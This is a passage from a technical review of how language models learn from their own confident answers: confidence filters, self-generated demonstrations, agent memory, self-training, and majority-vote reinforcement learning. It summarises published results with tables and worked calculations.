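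These were models trained for a single task, but thresholds can fail in a similar way with language models. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) used labelled questions to choose one threshold meant to keep the error rate below 10%. When the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. The main experiments defined difficulty by the same confidence score that set the threshold, which could by itself have produced this result, but the failure persisted when a different model was used to define difficulty.

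In a test without such a shift, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard science questions kept errors within the limit in every trial for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, Qwen answered 48% of the questions instead of 85%, and Llama 48% instead of 70%. Setting these thresholds also requires labelled examples from each group, at least 30 in the experiments.

The types of error can also differ between groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that rejecting uncertain predictions of people's income improved overall performance but left gaps of up to 0.4 between groups' false-negative rates, the widest being between white men and black women. Also rejecting predictions at high risk of unfairness reduced the largest gap to 0.2, but this only works for biases that someone has thought to look for.

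### Quotas, diversity and reweighting

Quotas keep one label from crowding out the others, but they force errors when a label is rare, as with the malicious commands. If 26 of 512 items, about 5%, are truly positive, a quota of 64 positives must contain at least 38 wrong ones:

wrong positives ≥ quota − true positives in the pool = 64 − 26 = 38

With 64 correct negatives added, at most 90 of the 128 demonstrations are right (70%), whereas labelling every item negative would be right 95% of the time. A quota of 64 forces errors unless at least 12.5% of the 512 items are positive. If only 5% are positive, the pool would need 1,280 items to avoid forced errors. A smaller quota for positives would also avoid them, but setting it requires estimating how common positives are, and the model's own predictions are a poor basis for that estimate if it favours one label. Quotas also don't prevent systematic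 errors within a label, since 64 confident "True" answers can all share the same mistake.

Diversity rules, such as COSP's similarity penalty or Auto-CoT's clusters, limit near-duplicate demonstrations. How much they reduce a systematic error depends on how similar the affected questions are. If the 60 systematic errors in the example all come from rewordings of one question, a diversity rule could cut them to one or two. But it may keep many of them if the model makes the same reasoning mistake on topics as different as trains, recipes and wages.

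Another option is to reweight the kept examples, drawing under-represented kinds more often. In the earlier pool of 500 easy and 500 hard questions, each of the 50 hard questions that passed would be six times as likely to enter a prompt as each of the 300 easy ones. This restores the balance between easy and hard, but the 50 are still the hard questions on which the model was most confident, so they may not resemble the other 450. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of question that never passed. Rare kinds are most at risk of being lost this way, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that rejecting answers by confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups.

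Choosing some examples at random reduces every kind of selection bias but lets in more errors. Sahoo and colleagues did this as a baseline by mixing random noise into the confidence score. One model's alternative score did no better than noise on their second dataset. In the 1,000-prediction example, drawing half the demonstrations from the kept set and half from the whole set gives an accuracy of about 76%. The systematic error then makes up 13% of the demonstrations and just over half of the errors, down from 86% of the errors.

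### IterPSD: choosing the next questions to label

A selection rule can also be used earlier, to choose which questions the model labels next. Gu and colleagues designed IterPSD to do this and so limit the build-up of errors in their long prompts. Their previous method labels the whole pool in one pass, whereas IterPSD works in rounds and uses confident answers from one round as demonstrations in the next.

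1. Start with a few labelled demonstrations and a pool of unlabelled questions.
2. Choose a batch of questions, usually 500. In the best setting, 20% are the questions most similar to ones that already have labels, and 80% come from a diverse sample of the rest. (The text describes this as sampling from clusters, while the printed algorithm draws at random.)
3. Have the model answer the batch and give each answer a confidence score, with the labelled demonstrations and the self-generated ones kept so far in the prompt.
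4. Add the answers above the confidence threshold to the prompt.
5. If the prompt has more than 1,000 self-generated demonstrations, replace them with the 1,000 most confident answers from all rounds.
6. Repeat until no unlabelled questions remain.

The method includes similar questions because the model should find them easier to label with related examples in the prompt. But choosing only similar questions would keep the method close to its starting point. Gu and colleagues found that at least half of each batch should be diverse, because otherwise the demonstrations become homogeneous and bias later predictions. They compare this to confirmation bias in older self-training methods. The evidence for that minimum is thin, though, because the diverse shares listed for their experiments are 50%, 80% and 100%, with none below half.

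Diverse batches also don't guarantee diverse demonstrations. Steps 4 and 5 select by confidence alone, so a model could label questions on every topic and still keep mostly the easy ones. Choosing demonstrations for the final prompt evenly across the predicted labels prevents one label from dominating, but one type of question still can.

The results below are accuracies for GPT-4o-mini, with two ways of measuring confidence.

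| Task | Single pass, stated confidence | IterPSD, stated confidence | Single pass, agreement | IterPSD, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 75.7% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| CLINC, lower-scoring task | 69.0% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| CLINC, higher-scoring task | 90.0% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| FewEvent | 66.5% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| Financial PhraseBank | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

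The paper reports gains of up to 6.8%, a relative figure for the rise from 73.5% to 78.5% on one of the two CLINC tasks, whose names appear to be swapped between the paper's tables. The absolute gain is five points, or ten more correct answers out of 200, in a single trial. On the same task, IterPSD gained nothing when it used stated confidence, while on FewEvent nearly all the gain came with stated confidence.

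IterPSD never did worse than the single pass in these tests, which is mildly encouraging. But the team tried three values for each of three settings and used the best, which probably favours IterPSD. Later rounds also have more demonstrations in the prompt as well as a different choice of questions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. On translation, IterPSD brought no consistent gain. The team attributes this to the process ending within two or three rounds, because each round has to add at least 100 demonstrations and translation quality usually starts to fall after about 200.

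### Starting with easy questions

Demonstrations drawn mostly from easy questions may still help models answer hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using four question sets that ranged from primary-school science to college-level science and maths. They either put 8 to 10 examples in the prompt or trained the model on them. On hard questions, easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement over zero-shot accuracy that hard examples gave. They hypothesise that examples, whether easy or hard, bring out knowledge the model already has. They also found that easy examples can be better than hard ones if the hard ones have more wrong labels. This is the best argument for selecting by confidence, since a model's labels are usually more accurate on questions it finds easy. But the easy examples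 in these tests had labels from the datasets, so they did not include the confident errors that a confidence filter would let through.

Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty for language models, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Models did best at levels close to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on many subjects, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest level did well on neighbouring levels, but its performance dropped quickly in the harder half. When the training and test levels were far apart, fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level.

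Hase and colleagues put examples in prompts, as the selection loop does, but mostly defined difficulty by human measures. Kordi and colleagues defined it by what models get wrong, which is closer to what a confidence filter selects on, but they only tested fine-tuning. Testing only fine-tuning may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training only on simple problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, though accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex. Easy demonstrations therefore probably help with somewhat harder questions, but they can't be relied on for the hardest.

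Large sets of easy examples may also bring diminishing returns. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that very easy training data can match the test questions poorly, and finds that the best level of difficulty rises with the amount of data. If this also holds for prompts, a filter that keeps only the easiest questions would do more harm in a prompt with 1,000 demonstrations than in one with eight.

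Curriculum learning is a different strategy that starts with easy questions and adds harder ones later. The order seems to matter little when the model eventually sees the same range of questions. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems and found that easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order, with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, more than twice as many as any in training, reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that putting easier text first in pre-training usually helped early on, but that the advantage narrowed as training continued.

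These experiments used known solutions or ordinary text, so the order could not affect whether the labels were right. When a model writes its own labels, there is more reason to start with easy questions, because accurate answers to them can help it label slightly harder ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written in reverse. They then had it label sums one digit longer, trained it on those answers and repeated the process. The model reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums without being given any more correct answers. On multiplication and mazes, the same approach failed because errors accumulated, and it worked only after the team filtered the model's answers by length or majority vote.

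Lee and colleagues could tell how hard each sum was by counting its digits, so they could make sure that every length entered the training data in turn. A confidence filter on ordinary questions has no such schedule and adds a harder question only once the model's confidence in its answer passes the threshold. That confidence can rise because the model learned something useful from earlier demonstrations or because they made it more confident in a mistake.

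## How a wrong demonstration affects later answers

A confident mistake that passes the filter does harm only if it changes the model's later answers. In the five-claim example, the wrong answer about the Great Wall, used as a demonstration, still correctly shows that the questions are short factual claims and that each answer is one word, True or False. It also suggests a rule for matching claims to labels, and if the model wrote out its reasoning ("the wall is thousands of kilometres long, so it must be visible"), the demonstration also shows a style of argument. Only the rule and the reasoning can lead to more mistakes, so the harm depends on how much the model relies on them.

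### The dispute over correct labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that models relied surprisingly little on the demonstrations having correct labels. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by zero to five points. Other changes lowered them more. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

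Models performed better with demonstrations whose labels were all wrong than with no demonstrations. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these demonstrations kept at least 92% of the improvement from correctly labeled ones. The exception was GPT-J on classification, where performance dropped by nearly 10 points.

Some of these models were barely better than guessing on many of the datasets even with correct labels, however, and wrong labels can't do much harm there. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objects that averaging over datasets hides large differences. It fits a straight line for each of 17 classification datasets:

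accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of demonstrations with correct labels)

The slope β₁ is how many points of accuracy are lost for each point of label correctness lost. It was about 0.31 over all the datasets, but ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. The datasets with slopes below 0.1 were mostly ones the model could hardly do.

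These slopes can be used to estimate roughly how much a filter improves final accuracy. In the earlier example with 1,000 predictions, filtering raised label accuracy from 70% to 81%. That would add about 3.4 points to final accuracy at a slope of 0.31, and about nine at 0.815. The experiments with Llama models on GSM8K implied a slope of only about 0.14.

The effect of a wrong label also depends on the prediction method. Min and colleagues' main comparison used the "channel" method, which asks how probable the question is given each label instead of how probable each label is given the question. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports that a model is less sensitive to wrong labels when it uses this method, or when its bias toward particular labels is corrected. Bias correction usually improved accuracy too. These two effects make it attractive for self-generated demonstrations, where some labels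 are bound to be wrong.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Consistently wrong labels, unlike random ones, follow a rule that a capable model can learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels in two-label tasks. With every label reversed, a positive film review was labelled "negative". The change had little effect on small models. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them reversed, far below the 50% that guessing would give, because it had learned the reversed rule and was applying it to new questions.

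Training on instructions made models more resistant to reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% accuracy, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. In later experiments with LLaMA and Falcon models, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that reversed labels usually made performance significantly worse.

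A simple calculation shows why consistency matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a model weighs two rules for its True/False demonstrations. One is "label a claim True if it is true", and the other is "label a claim True if most people believe it". Suppose also that under either rule, a demonstration has the label the rule predicts 90% of the time. Then each demonstration on which the rules disagree changes the odds between them by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9:

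odds of "popular belief" = starting odds × 9^(labels that fit only popular belief − labels that fit only truth)

Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "truth" over "popular belief", and the prompt contains 64 demonstrations. Sixty are easy claims with correct labels, which fit both rules and so don't change the odds. The other four are common misconceptions that the model has labelled True. Together they multiply the odds in favour of "popular belief" by 9⁴ = 6,561. That rule is then favoured by about 6.6 to 1, although 94% of the labels are correct.

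Scattered errors can cancel out or have no effect. If the model labels two of the misconceptions True and two False, their effects cancel. If it labels "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" False, the label fits neither rule, so the odds don't change. A confidence filter tends to remove scattered errors and keep consistent ones, so experiments with random labels probably understate the harm that the remaining errors can do. Experiments that reverse every label exaggerate that harm, because a working filter rarely lets through more wrong answers than right ones.

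### One wrong example among eight

Language models don't weigh evidence as neatly as this calculation assumes, and recent work suggests that a single bad example can have far more influence than it should. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used two tasks that models can do only by learning from the prompt. One is to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for, and the other is to learn what invented words mean. They then changed one demonstration to follow a different rule, such as multiplication where all the others used addition.

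One such change lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. The damage persisted with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct. Under the assumptions above, seven correct demonstrations and one wrong one would favour the correct rule by 9⁶ (about 530,000) to 1.

When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the wrong demonstration's rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

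The team also found traces of both rules in the models' middle layers, with a preference for one appearing only in the late layers. Near the output, one wrong example lowered the probability of the correct rule from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong rule from zero to 0.22. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the prompt, improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads reduced it.

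A filter would have to be very accurate to keep every wrong answer out of a prompt. If 81% of the answers it keeps are right, about four in five prompts with eight randomly drawn demonstrations contain at least one wrong answer. If 95% are right, about one in three prompts still do.

But these tasks were designed to be a worst case. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and no prior knowledge of the answers. On factual questions, knowledge from pre-training reduces the influence of a wrong demonstration. That would fit COSP's results, in which wrong demonstrations did more harm with weaker models and harder tasks.

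### Correct demonstrations that mislead

A demonstration can also do harm without containing any mistake. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment and updated the labels to match. A typical result was "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative. They then used the edited reviews as demonstrations for ordinary reviews.

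With all 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, and Llama-2-7B's from 96.4% to 56.9%. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered accuracy only slightly, so the drop was not simply a failure to identify the task. According to the paper, the edited reviews make reversal look like part of the rule, and the models then apply it to reviews that need no reversing.

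The effect was weaker on logic problems, where the team added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled their order. On the hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it scored without demonstrations. Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. The largest recent models were also almost unaffected on the film reviews.

Larger models resist the demonstrations with edited reviews, but they were also the ones that followed reversed labels. Both results make sense if larger models are better at working out which rule the demonstrations really follow. That rule is correct for the edited reviews but wrong for the reversed labels, so a larger model is not necessarily safer when a filter keeps the same mistake many times.

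The effect of a bad demonstration also depends on its position, and this varies by model. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last, nearest the question, and 72.9% when they were placed at random. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest when they came first. So moving doubtful demonstrations to one end of the prompt is not a reliable fix.

In a selection loop, the accuracy of the kept answers is an incomplete measure of their quality. If the most confident answers all come from one unusual type of question, they can mislead the model even when they are all correct.

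### Agents that reuse their own work

The studies so far put chosen errors into a prompt once. AI agents with a memory come closer to the full feedback loop, because they store their completed tasks and later retrieve similar ones as demonstrations. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans the path of a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for what to store.

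| What the agent adds to its memory | Patient records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approves (coarse selection) | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matches the correct answer (strict selection) | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of the three agents. Strict selection, which filters by an answer key, was best for all three. Coarse selection is the closest to a confidence filter because it relies on a model's own judgement. It nearly doubled accuracy on patient records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with its original memory. On network attacks, the first three rules differ by less than the margin of error for 1,200 cases.

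The number of stored examples doesn't explain why strict selection did better at driving. The driving agent ended with 1,161 records under coarse selection and 1,178 under strict selection, yet the success rates were 14 points apart.

The patient-record agent shows that a filter can be useful even when it lets through many errors. Under coarse selection it added about 1,780 records but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of what it stored was wrong. It still did far better than when it stored everything. The filter was the model's own signal that it had finished the task, which probably screened out attempts that had broken down completely.

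To isolate the effect of wrong answers, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of the driving agent for each storage rule. This version retrieved the same past tasks, but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. At first, the agent did worse than its corrected version under every storage rule. When it stored everything or used coarse selection, the gap widened as it worked through more tasks. With strict selection, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent slightly outperformed its corrected version. With correct paths, coarse selection and storing everything performed about equally well, which suggests that errors in the stored answers mattered more than which tasks the agent had kept.

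Errors spread because the agents tended to copy. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right, but it also means that an error is most likely to be repeated on tasks similar to the one where it first occurred. GPT-3 copied in the same way on the potato problem in the Auto-CoT experiments.

Deleting records that had led to poor results helped only when the agent could tell which results were poor. Deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against correct answers, but lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them, which is the only option in a loop without labels.

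### Mistakes that come back after deletion

Many agents store their past work along with rules and summaries drawn from it. Errors can persist in these rules and summaries too, and Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen might store the rule "look for the microwave in the cabinets".

1. The agent retrieves the rule for a new task and searches the cabinets.
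2. It stores a record of the task, including the search.
3. Later, it summarises several such records and writes a new rule that also recommends searching the cabinets.

Deleting the first rule now changes little, because the records it influenced and the rule derived from them are still there.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores only the raw records and whether each task succeeded. When a new task arrives, the agent either uses similar records directly or writes fresh advice from them, depending on what worked on similar tasks before. It discards any advice afterwards.

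Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Persistence with three other memory designs on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three models. After ten rounds, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% on new tasks, compared with 53.5% for storing raw records, 49.0% for storing rules and 49.3% for storing both. In a more direct test, the team changed only whether the agent kept or discarded its advice.

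| Model and task | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping advice gave worse results every time, but this doesn't prove that errors led to more errors, because old advice may fit new tasks badly. The direct evidence that they did is a correlation. In most of the six settings examined, rules derived from a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves. A rule counted as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often, which could also happen because the agent retrieved it for harder tasks. The title also overstates the case. An agent with no memory averaged about 40.6% on the same tests, and even the designs that stored rules averaged more than that.

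Wrong advice also seemed to do little immediate harm in a small test. On 30 tasks in simulated phone apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with incorrect advice, which is one task fewer than with no advice.

### Keeping the evidence with the example

Another remedy lets the agent check a stored lesson before following it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) began with 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without one. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to something the agent had followed from memory. The stored lesson itself was wrong in 20% of the 355 cases. In the other failures traced to memory, the agent misused a valid lesson, applied it where it didn't fit or overlooked a better one.

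According to one wrong lesson, the task of examining an object under a lamp was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The record of the task the lesson came from contradicted this, but the agent had no access to that record.

The WikiTrace system links each lesson to a summary of the task it came from and to the full record. The agent is prompted to consult these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. Over eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 with no memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked records. Failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory fell from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5% with the linked records.

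Rerunning the agent without any memory produced 9.7% of such failures, so many of the failures with memory must be ordinary variation between runs. Wrong or misapplied lessons accounted for 13 failures with WikiTrace and 26 with the lessons alone, which is clearer evidence that the links help. However, only WikiTrace's prompt included an instruction to check sources, so some of the benefit may come from the added caution.

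This may not work well for self-generated demonstrations. An agent's record contains facts from outside the model, such as an error message or the contents of a cupboard, but a self-generated answer usually has only the model's own reasoning behind it. Rereading that reasoning might expose an arithmetic mistake, but it won't correct a false belief about the Great Wall.

### Removing the examples

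The selection loop never changes the model's weights, so a team that finds its demonstrations are wrong can delete them all and return to the original model.

It can also test demonstrations one at a time. Qiu and colleagues define a demonstration's usefulness as

usefulness of a demonstration = error rate without it − error rate with it

A negative value means the demonstration does harm, whether or not its answer is correct. Measuring error rates requires some labelled questions. Without labels, a team can still count how many answers change when it removes each demonstration, and have a person look at the most influential demonstrations first.

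Deleting a bad demonstration is less likely to undo its effects once the loop has run for several rounds. Suppose the Great Wall answer was in the prompt when the model judged that the pyramids are visible from the Moon, and this second answer also became a demonstration. Deleting the first answer leaves the second in place. Plain bootstrapping has the same problem even though it replaces its labels in every round, because the old labels were in the prompt when the model produced the new ones.

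To fully undo the effect of a wrong demonstration, a team would have to record which demonstrations were in the prompt for each answer, then discard every answer that depended on the wrong one, directly or through other answers. If the loop draws its demonstrations at random, nearly all the answers could soon depend on it, and starting again from the zero-shot answers would be simpler. A team can restart this way until it trains the model on the answers, after which deleting them no longer removes their influence.

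## Training on confident answers: self-training and majority-vote rewards

Self-training is an older form of the selection loop that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The model trains on its most confident pseudo-labels as if they were correct, and the updated model then labels the examples again.

### Self-training before language models

David Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) is a well-known early example of self-training. The task was to determine which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky started with a few clues, for example that "plant" means a living thing near "life" and a factory near "manufacturing". A simple classifier learned from the sentences containing these clues, labelled the others, and added its most confident labels to the training data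 for the next round. Accuracy exceeded 96%. The method also assumed that a word usually keeps one meaning throughout a document, which let it correct a label that disagreed with the others in the same document.

Dong-Hyun Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) applied the idea to neural networks. The network treats its most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true label and revises these labels as it learns. Lee gave the pseudo-labels little weight early in training, when more of them are wrong, and more weight later.

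Arazo and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), called the main danger confirmation bias. A network that trains on its own wrong labels becomes more confident in them and so produces them again. They reduced the problem by training on blends of two images and by putting a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every batch, though the second method requires some labelled data.

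Co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, trains two classifiers on different information. When classifying web pages, for example, one classifier uses the words on the page and the other uses the words in links that point to it. Each learns from the labels the other is confident about, so a mistake that only one of them makes is less likely to reinforce itself. Co-training does nothing about mistakes that both make.

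*Co-rewarding* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by rewording each question and rewarding agreement between the answers to the two versions. A paraphrase is a fairly weak second source of information, though. It might expose an answer that depended on a stock phrase, but a model that has learned the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably repeat it in any wording.

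### When neighbouring examples correct an error

Self-training can also remove mistakes. Wei, Shen and colleagues worked out when it does so in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020). Their main condition is that wrong examples lie close to more numerous right ones. They call this expansion and require that, for every small enough group S of examples in the same class,

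P(S and its neighbours) ≥ c × P(S), with c > 1

Here P is a share of the data, and neighbours are examples so similar that they should have the same label, such as two slightly different photos of the same kind of bird.

Suppose a model has mislabelled 100 photos, and these have 300 correctly labelled neighbours. Training pushes the model to reproduce its pseudo-labels and also to give neighbours the same label, but it can't do both perfectly. Changing the 100 wrong labels means departing from fewer pseudo-labels than changing the 300 right ones, so training tends to remove the errors. But if the 100 photos are mostly neighbours of one another, the model can keep the wrong labels and still give most neighbours the same label.

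Scattered errors therefore have a good chance of being outnumbered, while a systematic error may fill a whole neighbourhood. The condition also assumes that examples with different labels are rarely neighbours, which is reasonable for photos but doubtful for short factual claims. For example, "91 is a prime number" and "97 is a prime number" differ by one digit but have opposite labels.

### Fine-tuning a language model on its majority answers

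Huang and colleagues applied self-training to large language models in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM answered each training question 32 times with written reasoning. The team used the most common final answer as the pseudo-label and fine-tuned PaLM on the responses that reached it. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly matching the 74.4% that a majority vote had achieved before training. Majority-vote accuracy rose to 82.1%.

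A much smaller model got worse with a similar procedure when it was given more unlabelled data. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, used a 3-billion-parameter model to read attributes such as pattern or lock type from shopping photos. The model first trained on a small labelled set. It then answered each unlabelled question seven times and trained on the answers that got more than half the votes. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 78.5% with 1,000 unlabelled product listings, but fell to about 66% with 5,000.

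Kulkarni suggests that a small model's responses are so alike that training on them concentrates the model's probability on a few outputs and reinforces early mistakes. Wrong votes can't be the whole explanation, because direct preference optimization, which used the same kind of votes, raised accuracy to 85.7% and kept improving as the pool grew. This method trains the model to prefer a response that matches the vote over one that doesn't. It needs both kinds of response to the same question, so it ignores questions on which all seven responses agree.

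The confidence threshold mattered less than the training method. Preference training scored 83.0% with a threshold of 30% agreement, 85.7% with 50%, 83.1% with 70% and 82.5% with 80%. A higher threshold left too few examples, while a lower one let in more errors.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a question and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a version that needs none:

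1. Take a small batch of questions and have the current model write several responses to each.
2. Treat the most common final answer to each question as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the weights, then repeat with new responses from the updated model.

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

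Other methods reward confidence directly, without a vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al.) compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that they failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low average entropy led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Results got worse more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from uniform.

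### How a majority answer gains probability

The majority reward has a simple effect on a single question, which He and colleagues derive from a standard training objective:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. The model that maximises this objective gives each response y the probability

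new(y) = old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response with the majority answer has a reward of 1, so training multiplies its probability by e^(1/β) before dividing by Z. Every other response has a reward of 0 and is multiplied by 1. If responses with the majority answer had a total probability of p, their new total is

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

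Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and p = 0.60, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1 over three rounds. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so the majority answer gains just as much when it is wrong. In the second row of this table, the majority answer is wrong and the right answer starts with a probability of 0.30.

| Probability of | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
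|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority answer, right or wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| The right answer, if the majority is wrong | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

These figures assume that each round reaches its optimum. A real training step moves only part of the way, so the rise is slower. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of four maths problems, with 1,024 responses per step. For each problem, the answer that was most common at the start remained the most common throughout. Its share of the responses rose from 7–15% to 18–40% after ten steps and to more than 98% after 50.

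The odds keep growing because each round starts from the model that the last round produced. If the penalty measured the distance from the original model instead, the majority answer's probability would stop rising at 0.80 in this example. That limit is useful only when β is large, since with β = 0.1 it would be above 0.9999.

If every question followed this formula, accuracy would approach the share of questions on which the model's initial majority answer was right. A model whose individual answers are right 45% of the time, but whose initial majority answer is right on 60% of questions, would end near 60%. The formula explains why accuracy rises at first, but not why it later fell far below its starting level in the longer experiments.

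### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote training did as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses per question and the strength of the KL penalty, but training eventually failed under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

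In a more extreme test, the team took a single set of votes on 1,024 questions and updated the weights 1,024 times without voting again. The model reached a perfect majority reward, and its accuracy on all three test sets dropped to zero. Fixed labels therefore didn't prevent collapse here, although they did prevent it in Shrivastava and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

How long the gains last depends on the model. He and colleagues tested seven models under settings that speed up collapse, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers. The team recommends this step count as a low-compute test of a model's potential. The test requires correct answers, contrary to the team's claim, because they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones.

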